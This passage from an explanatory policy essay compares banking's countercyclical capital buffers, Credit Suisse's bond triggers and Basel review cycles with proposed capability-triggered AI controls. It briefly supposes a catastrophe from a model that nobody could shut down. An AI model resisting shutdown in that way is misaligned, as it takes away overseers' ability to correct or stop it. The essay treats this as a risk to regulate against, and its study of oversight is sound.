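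The most serious difference between banking and AI is that a first AI disaster might be impossible to recover from. Banking crises are very costly, but countries survive them and their regulators can learn from them. A pathogen made with an AI model's help, or a model that nobody could shut down, might leave much less opportunity to improve the rules afterward.

How much this matters depends on whether small accidents come first. If one serious AI incident in 100 is a catastrophe, the chance that at least 20 smaller ones come before the first catastrophe is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If one in ten is a catastrophe, the chance is about 12%. Nobody knows the true share, and it may rise as models become more capable and people give them more access. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and so far the incident has changed companies' practices more than American law.

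### Could governments agree on triggers in advance?

Mehta proposes controls that would tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax in calmer periods, so that regulation depends less on crises. The main index would cover the preceding weeks or few quarters, but a model that crossed a published danger level in a test could trigger stricter controls at once. Officials would review the reporting rules at least yearly, with a faster process for new kinds of risk.

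The model for this is banking's countercyclical buffer, which national authorities are meant to raise during credit booms and release in a downturn. The guide is the gap between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. For a gap of between 2 and 10 percentage points, the suggested buffer is

$$2.5\% \times \frac{\text{gap} - 2}{8}$$

If debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. A bank with €400 billion of these assets would need another €5 billion of common equity. The formula is only a guide for the officials who set the buffer, and they normally give banks a year's notice of an increase.

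Releasing the buffer in a crisis has worked better than building it up beforehand. When the pandemic began, Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero and the United Kingdom from 1% to zero. Hernández de Cos cites evidence that such releases helped lending, while banks were reluctant to use buffers that authorities had not formally released. But many countries had little or nothing to release. The Federal Reserve has never raised its buffer above zero. The Bank of England announced an increase in March 2016 and cancelled it in July, before it took effect, because of the vote to leave the EU.

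Credit Suisse's failure also shows that numerical triggers can miss a crisis. The bank had issued bonds that would automatically lose their value or turn into shares if its common equity ratio fell to a set level, 7% for some and 5.125% for others. When the bank was failing, its reported ratio was about 14%, well above both triggers. The Swiss regulator ordered it to write off 16 billion francs of these bonds anyway. Investors sued, and in October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the order unlawful, a decision the regulator appealed.

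Scheduled revision has a somewhat better record. In 2016 the Committee said it would periodically review the interest-rate shocks that supervisors use to check banks, perhaps every five years. It finished the first update in 2024, about three years late, but members did not have to reopen all of Basel III. AI rules would need much more frequent reviews, and even yearly reviews could become a routine in which nothing changes.

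Banking therefore gives good reason to prepare measures in advance, but not to expect officials to tighten them during a boom. Several bank regulators have responded by keeping the countercyclical buffer above zero in normal times, so they can release it later without having had to predict the boom. For AI, this would mean starting with strict controls and relaxing them only when outside tests support it. OpenAI now uses a similar default for its most severe internal alerts. Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A government could apply the same principle over days or weeks by making stricter safeguards take effect automatically after a failed test and requiring officials to publish their reasons before lifting them.
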